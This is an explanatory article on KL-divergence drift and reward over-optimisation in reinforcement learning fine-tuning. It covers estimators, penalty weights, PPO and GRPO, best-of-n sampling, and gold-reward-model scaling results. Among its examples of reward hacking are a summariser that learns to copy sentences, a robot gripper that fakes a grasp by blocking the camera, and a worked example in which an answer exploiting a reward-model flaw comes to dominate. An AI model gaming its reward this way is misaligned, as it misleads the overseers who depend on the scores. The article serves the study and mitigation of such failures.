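# KL Divergence Drift and Over-optimisation in Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning

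## What is measured when a policy drifts from its reference?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning further trains models that already work, usually language models or robot controllers. The model produces outputs, a scoring procedure gives each output a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers use this method when judging an output is easier than writing an ideal one by hand. During training, the model's behaviour moves away from its starting point. Some of this movement is the improvement the developers wanted, but some can be damage, where the score keeps rising while the outputs stop improving or get worse.

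Researchers call the model in training a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the output is the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. For a robot, the situation is what its sensors register and the output is a movement. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the model, usually from before reinforcement learning. *Drift* is the growth of the gap between the policy and that copy during training.

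### Proxy reward and true reward

The score is nearly always a stand-in for something harder to measure. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wanted GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue book excerpts in a positive tone and to summarise articles. No formula exists for either goal, so they asked people to pick the best of four outputs and trained a second network, the *reward model*, to predict the picks. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored every output and the algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores. On summaries, the policy became what the team called a "smart copier", lifting whole sentences from the article. Human labellers liked the results very much. The team suspected that some labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, in which case the policy had learned to satisfy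 that test as well as the labellers' preferences.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a cruder example. OpenAI fitted a reward function to people's choices between pairs of short video clips of a simulated agent's behaviour. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding it. The developers dealt with this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

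Training maximises the *proxy reward*, while the *true reward* is what the designers wanted. The true reward usually can't be observed directly, so experiments replace it with something more trustworthy than the proxy, such as a stronger "gold" reward model, a held-out test, or the object's actual position in a simulator. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any mismatch between a training metric and the evaluations that matter, but its contrast with overfitting also applies to the narrower sense. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an over-optimised policy earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, and the problem is that the proxy doesn't accurately measure what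 the designers wanted.

### KL divergence has two directions

To study drift one needs a number for it, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outcomes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Q&A 2*, a page of notes for Lambert's course on the subject, explains it as the average extra message length from encoding data from $P$ with a code built for $Q$. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", which is loose because exchanging $P$ and $Q$ changes the value.

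Suppose the reference policy answers some question "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and that after training the policy answers "yes" 99% of the time. *Reverse KL* puts the policy first, and so averages over the policy's own outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy}\,\|\,\text{reference})=0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{0.5}+0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.5}\approx 0.64\ \text{nats}.$$

*Forward KL* puts the reference first and averages over the reference's outputs:

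$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{reference}\,\|\,\text{policy})=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01}\approx 1.61\ \text{nats}.$$

The policy has almost stopped giving the answer "no", which the reference gave half the time. Forward KL is large because "no" has a weight of 50% in its average, whereas in the reverse average it has a weight of 1%. If the policy dropped "no" altogether, reverse KL would rise only to $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, while forward KL would be infinite. If the roles are exchanged, so that the reference gives "yes" 99% of the time and the policy splits its answers evenly, the two original values swap. Reverse KL is then larger, because the policy often gives an answer that the reference almost never gave.

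Penalties in reinforcement learning fine-tuning mostly use reverse KL, which is practical partly because it is averaged over the policy's own samples, and training generates those anyway. As the example shows, however, a policy can lose a good deal of the reference's variety at a modest reverse KL. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers rather than scores) and instead measured drift as forward KL, averaged over general prompts that need not resemble the training task. A drift figure therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it as well as on the direction of the KL.

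### The penalised objective

The standard way to restrain drift is to subtract it from the reward. For prompts $x$ and responses $y$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $r$ the proxy reward. The weight $\beta$ works as an exchange rate: it fixes how much reward a nat of drift must buy to be worth having. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives,

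$$\pi_\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

where the sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The best policy is the reference with each response scaled up or down according to its reward. In the yes/no example, let "yes" earn 1 and "no" earn 0. With $\beta=1$ the optimum is 73% "yes", at a drift of 0.11 nats. Cutting $\beta$ to about 0.22 moves the optimum to 99%. With no penalty at all, the optimum is to say "yes" every time.

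Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy where the reward model is valid, since in the simplest version of their method the reward model was trained only on samples from the original language model. It also encourages varied outputs. In the tone experiments, the human judges rated only style, so the task relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

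The idea is older than language-model fine-tuning. KL control, a branch of control theory, studies agents that are penalised for departing from some prior behaviour. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) applied it to pretrained networks, keeping a frozen copy as the prior while reinforcement learning tuned the model to write melodies and design molecules. Dialogue agents came later, in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019), which trained chatbots on signals such as the sentiment of users' replies. Lambert's *Lecture 10* mistakenly credits them to the 2016 paper. Ziegler and colleagues cited both papers as the source of their constraint, and the penalty became a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a reward model built from human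 judgements.

### Drift is not step divergence

*Step divergence* is the KL divergence between the policy just before one update and the policy just after it. It is easy to confuse with drift, partly because the two most familiar training algorithms both limit the size of a step, and discussions of either algorithm often mention a "KL" and a "β".

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced the first of these, PPO. The algorithm collects a batch of outputs and keeps a copy of the policy that produced them, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. For each action it estimates an *advantage* $A$, which is how much better things turned out than a second network, the value function, had predicted. It then makes several passes over the batch, tracking the ratio $\rho=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$ between the new and old probabilities of action $a$ in situation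 $s$, and maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big).$$

When clipping is set to the paper's value of $\varepsilon=0.2$, there is no further gain from raising a good action's probability by more than a fifth, or from lowering a bad action's probability by more than a fifth. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 without clipping or any penalty.

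GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, keeps PPO's clipped ratio but drops the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question (64 in that work), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in a group of four is correct and rewards are 1 or 0, the correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all the answers earn the same reward, none differs from the mean, so the question adds nothing to the reward part of the update. PPO and GRPO also tend to place the reference penalty differently. The usual PPO recipe for language models subtracts it from the reward at each token, although the reward model's score usually arrives only at the end of the response, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)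 notes. GRPO adds the KL divergence to the loss as a separate term.

In both algorithms the clip compares the policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is a different model from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states. The policy can therefore move far from the reference over many updates without any single update going past the clip, and only the β term pulls it back. Suppose the reference gives a certain token a probability of 10%, and every batch favours that token. The first update can raise the probability to 12% before the clip removes the incentive to go further. The next batch starts from 12%, so its limit is 14.4%. After twelve updates the probability can reach 89%.

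The term "KL penalty" can be ambiguous. Schulman and colleagues also tested a variant of PPO with a "KL penalty" and a coefficient β, but its KL runs from the old policy to the new one, so it penalises step divergence, not drift from the reference. Some recent systems track a different gap, between the policy in training and the slightly outdated copy that generates its samples. Lambert describes several 2026 recipes that control this gap and have no reference penalty. The reference can also change during training. In the iterative version of GRPO, *DeepSeekMath* resets the reference to the current policy at the start of each round, which reduces measured drift to zero without returning the model to an earlier state.

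### Estimating KL from samples

The sum in the KL formula runs over every possible response. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so even a 24-token continuation can take roughly $10^{113}$ forms, and nobody can add those up. Trainers instead sample responses from the policy, look up the probability that each model gives them, and average some function of the two. (Diffusion policies, common in robotics, do not supply those probabilities so readily and need another calculation.) Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three such functions, which most training code now knows by the names he gave them. Write $r=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for a response $y$ sampled from the policy; this $r$ is a ratio and has nothing to do with reward. Then

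$$k_1=-\log r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log r)^2,\qquad k_3=(r-1)-\log r.$$

The first, $k_1$, applies the definition of reverse KL to one sample. Its average is correct, but it is negative whenever the sampled response is more likely under the reference than under the policy, so a small batch can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative. The second, $k_2$, squares the log-ratio, which prevents negative estimates but introduces a bias. For $k_3$, Schulman added $r-1$ to $k_1$. That term averages to zero over the policy's samples, so the mean stays correct, and the result cannot be negative because $\log r$ never exceeds $r-1$.

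Schulman tested the three estimators on pairs of bell curves. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations were much closer (2 times the true value for $k_1$ and about 1.7 times for the other two), but the bias of $k_2$ had grown from 0.2% to 25%. He concluded that $k_3$ looked strictly better than $k_2$.

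That conclusion depends on the two distributions overlapping well. Here are the values for the yes/no example, where the policy says "yes" 99% of the time and the reference 50%:

| Sampled answer | Chance under the policy | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 99% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| "no" | 1% | −3.91 | 7.65 | 45.09 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.64 |

The averages for $k_1$ and $k_3$ match the true reverse KL of 0.64, while the average for $k_2$ is less than half of that. With ten samples per batch, about nine batches in ten will contain no "no". In those batches $k_3$ is 0.19, under a third of the true value, but a single "no" in a batch raises it above 4. $k_1$ varies much less here. A policy that rarely produces some of its reference's common outputs can therefore show a low $k_3$ curve with occasional spikes, and the low stretches are not good evidence that drift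 is small. The choice of estimator can also affect training itself. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) found that some ways of putting $k_1$ or $k_3$ into the objective destabilise training.

KL figures also depend on how response length is handled. Whole-response KL sums the log-ratios of all the tokens, while many implementations average them per token, as the KL term in *DeepSeekMath*'s loss does. In one set of experiments, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 8 nats on 24-token continuations, or a third of a nat per token. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would have a whole-response KL of 333 nats, whereas a whole-response KL of 8 nats over the same length would be only 0.008 nats per token. Comparing a whole-response figure with a per-token one can therefore make a barely changed model look very different from its reference, or the reverse. Even within a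 single run, the whole-response figure can rise while the per-token figure stays flat if responses grow longer during training.

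## Why does the divergence grow during training?

Successful training always causes some drift. A policy with the same output probabilities as the reference would get the same average reward. Increasing that reward requires shifting probability from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones, and KL divergence measures this shift. How fast the drift grows depends largely on whether successive updates push the policy in the same direction. Random errors in the updates add further drift, which on average does not increase reward.

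### Moving probability towards reward

The exact optimum of the penalised objective takes only a few lines to derive. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Since $r(y)=\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both terms fit under one logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

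The denominators don't add up to one over all responses. Dividing them by their sum, $Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper distribution $\pi_\star$, and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\star),\qquad \pi_\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so training can only affect the KL term. That term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi_\star$, which is therefore the optimum. Mathematicians call $\pi_\star$ an exponential tilt of the reference. Its drift follows from the definition of KL:

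$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\star\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{\text{average reward under }\pi_\star}{\beta}-\ln Z.$$

Suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt: an ordinary one, a good one, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The answers' proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. Before training, the average true reward is 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08.

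At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the three probabilities by 1, $e\approx2.718$ and $e^2\approx7.389$. The results are 0.900, 0.245 and 0.074, which sum to $Z=1.219$, and dividing by $Z$ gives 0.739, 0.201 and 0.061. The average proxy reward is now 0.322, so the drift is 0.322/1 − ln 1.219, or about 0.12 nats. The same steps for smaller β give the other rows:

| β | Before rescaling | Z | Final probabilities (ordinary, good, exploiting) | Proxy reward | KL in nats | True reward |
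|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 1 | 0.900, 0.090, 0.010 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.900, 0.245, 0.074 | 1.219 | 0.739, 0.201, 0.061 | 0.32 | 0.322 − 0.198 = 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.900, 0.665, 0.546 | 2.111 | 0.426, 0.315, 0.259 | 0.83 | 1.665 − 0.747 = 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | 0.900, 4.914, 29.810 | 35.623 | 0.025, 0.138, 0.837 | 1.81 | 7.246 − 3.573 = 3.67 | −0.70 |

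The proxy reward rises from each row to the next, while the true reward rises and then falls. Both high-scoring answers gain from the tilt, but the good one starts out nine times as likely as the exploit, so at first it takes most of the probability that the ordinary answer loses. Each cut in β raises the exploit's probability relative to the good answer's, and the exploit becomes the more likely of the two once β falls below about 0.46. The true reward peaks at a drift of about 0.21 nats, and beyond 0.79 nats the policy is worse than it was before training. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the exploiting answer. Its drift is then ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, because the reference gave that answer one time in a hundred.

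Even a better algorithm has to move the model away from the reference to raise the average reward. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that the average reward can rise by at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ if the reward is "sub-Gaussian" under the reference, which means that extreme scores are no more common than under a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A gain of σ therefore needs a divergence of at least 0.5 nats, a gain of 2σ at least 2 nats, and a gain of 3σ at least 4.5 nats. The limit is looser if extreme scores are more common.

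*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of KL during training. Its explanation is that a small policy change of size ε raises reward in proportion to ε, because the initial policy has not yet been optimised for that reward, while KL grows only in proportion to ε². Early gains in reward therefore add little KL, and later gains of the same size add more.

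### Small steps add up

The ε² also governs how drift accumulates over a run. Take a policy that starts by answering "yes" half the time. Moving to 52% "yes" costs 0.0008 nats, and moving to 54% costs 0.0032 nats, four times as much for twice the distance. The general version, for small changes to a model with many parameters, is

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,$$

where Δ lists the change in every parameter and $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. To build $F$, one takes the gradient of an output's log-probability with respect to the parameters, multiplies that vector by its own transpose, and averages over the policy's outputs. The product $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ is then the average squared change in log-probability that Δ causes. A parameter that barely affects the outputs can move a long way at little cost, while a sensitive one can't.

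*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this formula for the drift of a model that learns one task after another. The formula has no term proportional to Δ because KL is at its minimum when the two policies coincide, so its slope there is zero. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) applies the same formula to step divergence with the two policies in the opposite order, which makes no difference for small changes.

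Now let a run make $N$ updates, each with step divergence δ. If all the updates are identical, the total change is $N$ times one step, and squaring it gives a drift of $N^2\delta$. If the updates point in unrelated directions, the square contains each step's own contribution, $N\delta$ in all, plus cross terms between different steps, which average to zero. With δ = 0.0001 nats and $N$ = 300:

- aligned steps give 300² × 0.0001 = 9 nats;
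- uncorrelated steps give 300 × 0.0001 = 0.03 nats.

The 9 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the formula holds for small changes and $F$ itself changes as the policy moves. But the two results differ by a factor of 300.

Real runs look much more like the aligned case. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained GPT-3-type models with PPO against learned reward models, mostly without a KL penalty. KL from the initial policy grew approximately quadratically with the number of steps, whereas with uncorrelated steps of constant size it would have grown linearly. With larger penalties, KL levelled off. Gao and colleagues also point out that PPO's own limit on step size makes KL grow much more slowly. Their 6-billion-parameter policy drifted less than their 1.2-billion-parameter policy over the same number of steps.

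Larger steps later in training could also bend the curve upwards, so it helps to look at the parameters directly. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as comparison with a known answer. They fitted a straight line to each weight's path over training and scored the fit with R², which is 1 for a perfect line. In the main run, over 70% of the weights scored above 0.7, and the scores centred near 0.8, compared with about 0.4 for supervised fine-tuning of the same base model. The log-probabilities of tokens in a fixed set of texts also changed almost linearly. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and several algorithms, and it also held with a different optimiser.

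Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, went further and reduced each weight matrix's path to a single direction. Movement along that direction was nearly linear in the number of steps, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. They then extended the line from the first 15% of a run, without further training. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, the extrapolated weights scored 71.6% on the MATH benchmark. The full run had raised the model's score from 48.2% to 71.5%.

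Some of this straightness would appear by chance. A single weight wandering at random gives an average R² of about 0.44, so a typical value of 0.8 indicates a steady direction. The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wei and colleagues' procedure gives about 0.96 when applied to a random walk in many dimensions. Their extrapolation result is much better evidence, because there would be no reason to expect higher accuracy from extending a random walk in a straight line.

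### Noise moves the policy too

Training estimates each update from a limited number of sampled responses. According to *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), this estimate is noisy partly because the gradient for a response sums contributions from thousands of tokens, most of which have nothing to do with the reward. If a correct solution happens to open with "Let us" and the wrong ones open with "We", the update makes "Let us" more likely. A later batch may have the opposite effect, but these changes rarely cancel exactly.

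Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, show what happens when updates are pure noise with an average of zero. The expected squared distance from the starting parameters still grows in proportion to the number of updates. Luo and colleagues put signal and noise into one formula. For a parameter whose gradient has mean μ and variance $V$, the expected squared movement after $N$ updates at learning rate η is

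$$\eta^2\,(N^2\mu^2+N V).$$

The steady part grows with $N^2$ and the noise with $N$, so even a small steady part eventually dominates. Suppose each step still has a divergence of 0.0001 nats, but only 1% of it comes from the steady part. After 300 steps, the steady part contributes 300² × 0.000001 = 0.09 nats, and the noise contributes about 300 × 0.000099 = 0.03 nats. The steady part would then account for three quarters of the drift, even though any single update would look almost random. This fits the finding of Wang, Liu and colleagues that noisy individual updates add up to a stable direction.

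Noise matters more when responses to the same prompt get similar rewards. Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by how much their responses' rewards varied. The gradient from the task reward shrank as that variation fell, but some remained even in the lowest group, where it carried almost no useful signal. GRPO can make this worse because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a judge model gives one answer 0.51 and the other three 0.50, perhaps by accident, the resulting advantages are the same as for one correct answer and three wrong ones.

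Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested the extreme case of noisy rewards by assigning them at random. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on stored responses, with 16 runs of 500 updates for each combination of checkpoint and response set. The average gain in accuracy ranged from 0.6 to 13.7 percentage points, and the best run raised a checkpoint's accuracy from 13.5% to 80.0%. The policy moved a long way even though the rewards carried no information about which answers were correct. They attribute the gains to useful behaviour the model already has, which the prompt brings out and some runs reinforce by luck. A related checkpoint started at 20.5% accuracy and stayed between 14.5% and 23% when they trained it on prompts of random tokens with no maths instruction.

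Wei and colleagues found that most of the movement outside the main direction was unnecessary. Discarding it preserved nearly all of the accuracy gain, and extrapolating along five or ten directions did about a point worse than extrapolating along one. Gao and colleagues note more generally that a policy can change in ways that raise KL without raising either the proxy or the gold reward.

### Best-of-n sampling spends KL differently

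There is a way to optimise against a reward model without updating any parameters. *Best-of-n sampling* draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The procedure as a whole still acts as a new policy, because it gives high-scoring responses more often than the reference does, and its KL from the reference is usually given as

$$\mathrm{KL}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

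To see where this comes from, rank all the reference's possible responses by reward, and let $u$ be the probability that a fresh draw scores lower than a given response. For ordinary draws, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The KL between those two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

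The formula gives about 5.9 nats for $n$ = 1,000 and 10 nats for $n$ = 60,000. Doubling $n$ adds at most ln 2 (about 0.69) nats, while doubling the length of a run with aligned steps quadruples its drift.

Mroueh shows that the formula is exact when there are infinitely many possible responses, no two have the same reward, and the reward's distribution is continuous and strictly increasing. Language models produce discrete text, so for them the formula is generally an upper bound on the true KL, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their counterexample, which has two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds ln 2, while the formula grows without limit as $n$ increases. The bound is close when the $n$ draws are unlikely to contain the same response twice. For example, if no response has a probability above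 one in a billion, their result puts the error at $n$ = 1,000 below 0.002 nats. The formula is therefore often reasonable for long free-form answers but can be badly wrong for multiple-choice questions.

In the three-answer example, best-of-10 gives the ordinary answer only when all ten draws are ordinary, with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349. It gives the exploiting answer when at least one draw is the exploit, with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096. The good answer has the remaining probability of 0.556. The actual KL is 0.90 nats, compared with 1.40 from the formula, and the true reward is 0.46. The exponential tilt at β = 0.5 had almost the same drift, 0.92 nats, but a true reward of only 0.06. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so the exploit gains nothing from the size of its lead in score, while the tilt multiplies its probability by $e^4$. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments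 that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods.

### Reading a KL curve

Drift isn't harmful in itself. In the three-answer example, the first 0.2 nats of drift brought only improvement, and the later damage came from the flaw in the proxy. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained the same models on two different rewards, without any KL penalty. One reward checked whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct. The other was the probability that the base model gave to the response, a poor proxy that favours short responses. With the correctness reward, the last checkpoint of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 66.9% on the MATH-500 test, compared with 66.8% for the checkpoint chosen by early stopping. With the probability reward, the score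 fell from 63.5% at the early-stopped checkpoint to 19.6% at the end.

A KL curve that stays close to zero can be a bad sign, because it can mean that training has barely changed the policy. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to language models that pass their internal state repeatedly through the same layers. In a successful run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, KL rose from 0.013 to 0.084. In a run on the harder MATH problems, KL reached only 0.003, and the policy stayed close to its initial state throughout. In four further runs at a very low learning rate, KL was still near 0.0002 after 94 to 421 steps, so these runs couldn't show whether the method worked.

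The shape of the KL curve is more informative than its height. If updates keep the same size and direction, the square root of KL grows linearly, whereas if they are uncorrelated noise, KL itself grows linearly. If the square root starts to curve upwards, the updates have become larger or better aligned, or the policy has entered a region where the same parameter change affects its outputs more. Any of these is a reason to check the outputs and a held-out measure of true reward, because KL doesn't measure whether the additional change in the policy is useful.

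Some training runs, such as those using iterative GRPO, reset the reference model between rounds. In their analysis of repeated training rounds, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of KL adds up across rounds, rather than KL itself. Under that assumption, two rounds that each show 2 nats would leave the policy about 8 nats from the original model. If the rounds moved the policy in unrelated directions, the total would be nearer 4. A KL chart that restarts at zero after each reset shows neither total, so it helps to keep the original model and occasionally measure KL against it.

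An average can also hide where the policy has changed. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) sets out how whole-response KL is a sum of the expected KLs at each token. A total of 5 nats over 1,000 tokens could therefore come from slight changes in wording throughout, or from one nat at each of five tokens that determine which method the model uses or whether it refuses.

Training code normally measures KL on prompts from the current task. Luo and colleagues point out that this measurement tracks behaviour on earlier tasks only if their prompts are similar enough to the current ones. A flat KL curve on maths problems is therefore weak evidence that the model still handles other requests as it did before. This matters because *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as later maths fine-tuning moved models further from their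 starting point.

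## How does true performance change as the divergence rises?

In the three-answer example, true reward peaked at a drift of 0.21 nats and then fell, but the rewards in that example were invented. Finding the peak for a real model requires measuring true reward at many points along a run. This is expensive with human judges, because the differences between neighbouring points are small and detecting each one takes many comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this cost in 2022 by using a model in place of human judges, and most later measurements follow their design.

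### The gold reward model experiments

Gao and colleagues took a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human comparisons and treated its score as the true reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one this *gold* model scored higher as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the proxies, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

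The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fitted the gold curves well. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the initial policy's score set to zero,

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. This β comes from fitting the curve and is not the weight of the KL penalty.

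Gao and colleagues didn't derive either formula from a theory; they tried several shapes and kept the ones that fitted and extrapolated best. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n$ = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the scores well up to $n$ = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d=0$, so it can't be right for very small drifts.

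### Where the peak lies

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d=\frac{\alpha}{2\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is at

$$d=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}-1\right),$$

and substituting this back gives a peak score of $\beta d$.

Take α = 1 and two values of β for reinforcement learning. These numbers are illustrative, not measured:

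| KL in nats | $d$ | Gold score, β = 0.5 | Gold score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.31 | 1.45 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 55 | 7.39 | 0.00 | 1.48 |

Cutting β by a fifth nearly triples the KL at the peak and raises the peak score by about a third. The curve is fairly flat near the top. Under this formula, stopping at half or double the best KL loses less than 8% of the possible gain, whatever the values of α and β. Stopping at four times the best KL loses 39%, and at 7.4 times the score is back to its starting value. So a developer needs to know the order of magnitude of the best KL, but not its exact value.

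For best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.25 would put the peak at $d=2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to roughly 150 draws.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models moved it furthest. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell smoothly as the reward model grew. The two columns of the table could therefore represent a smaller and a larger reward model.

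Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then selects for both true reward and noise, in proportion to their variances. If the noise has a third of the variance of the true reward, three quarters of any proxy gain is a gain in true reward. That fraction stays constant, so this kind of noise makes the gains smaller but can't make the gold score fall. The gold score can fall only if the errors get worse as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to errors like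 this.

An imperfect proxy doesn't always make true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that overstates every reward by the same constant. This proxy ranks all outputs correctly, so selecting by it does no harm. The paper also cites an analysis of methods that select among outputs without training, in which true reward can instead rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

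More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while using 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

Policy size made surprisingly little difference in a comparison of only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy, but both reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

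Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh outputs during the run. If each of $k$ rounds covers an equal share of the distance $d$, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gold score of $\beta d\log k$. Gao and colleagues expected this prediction to hold only up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later tested this approach against a gold model and found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round and that improvements levelled off after three rounds.

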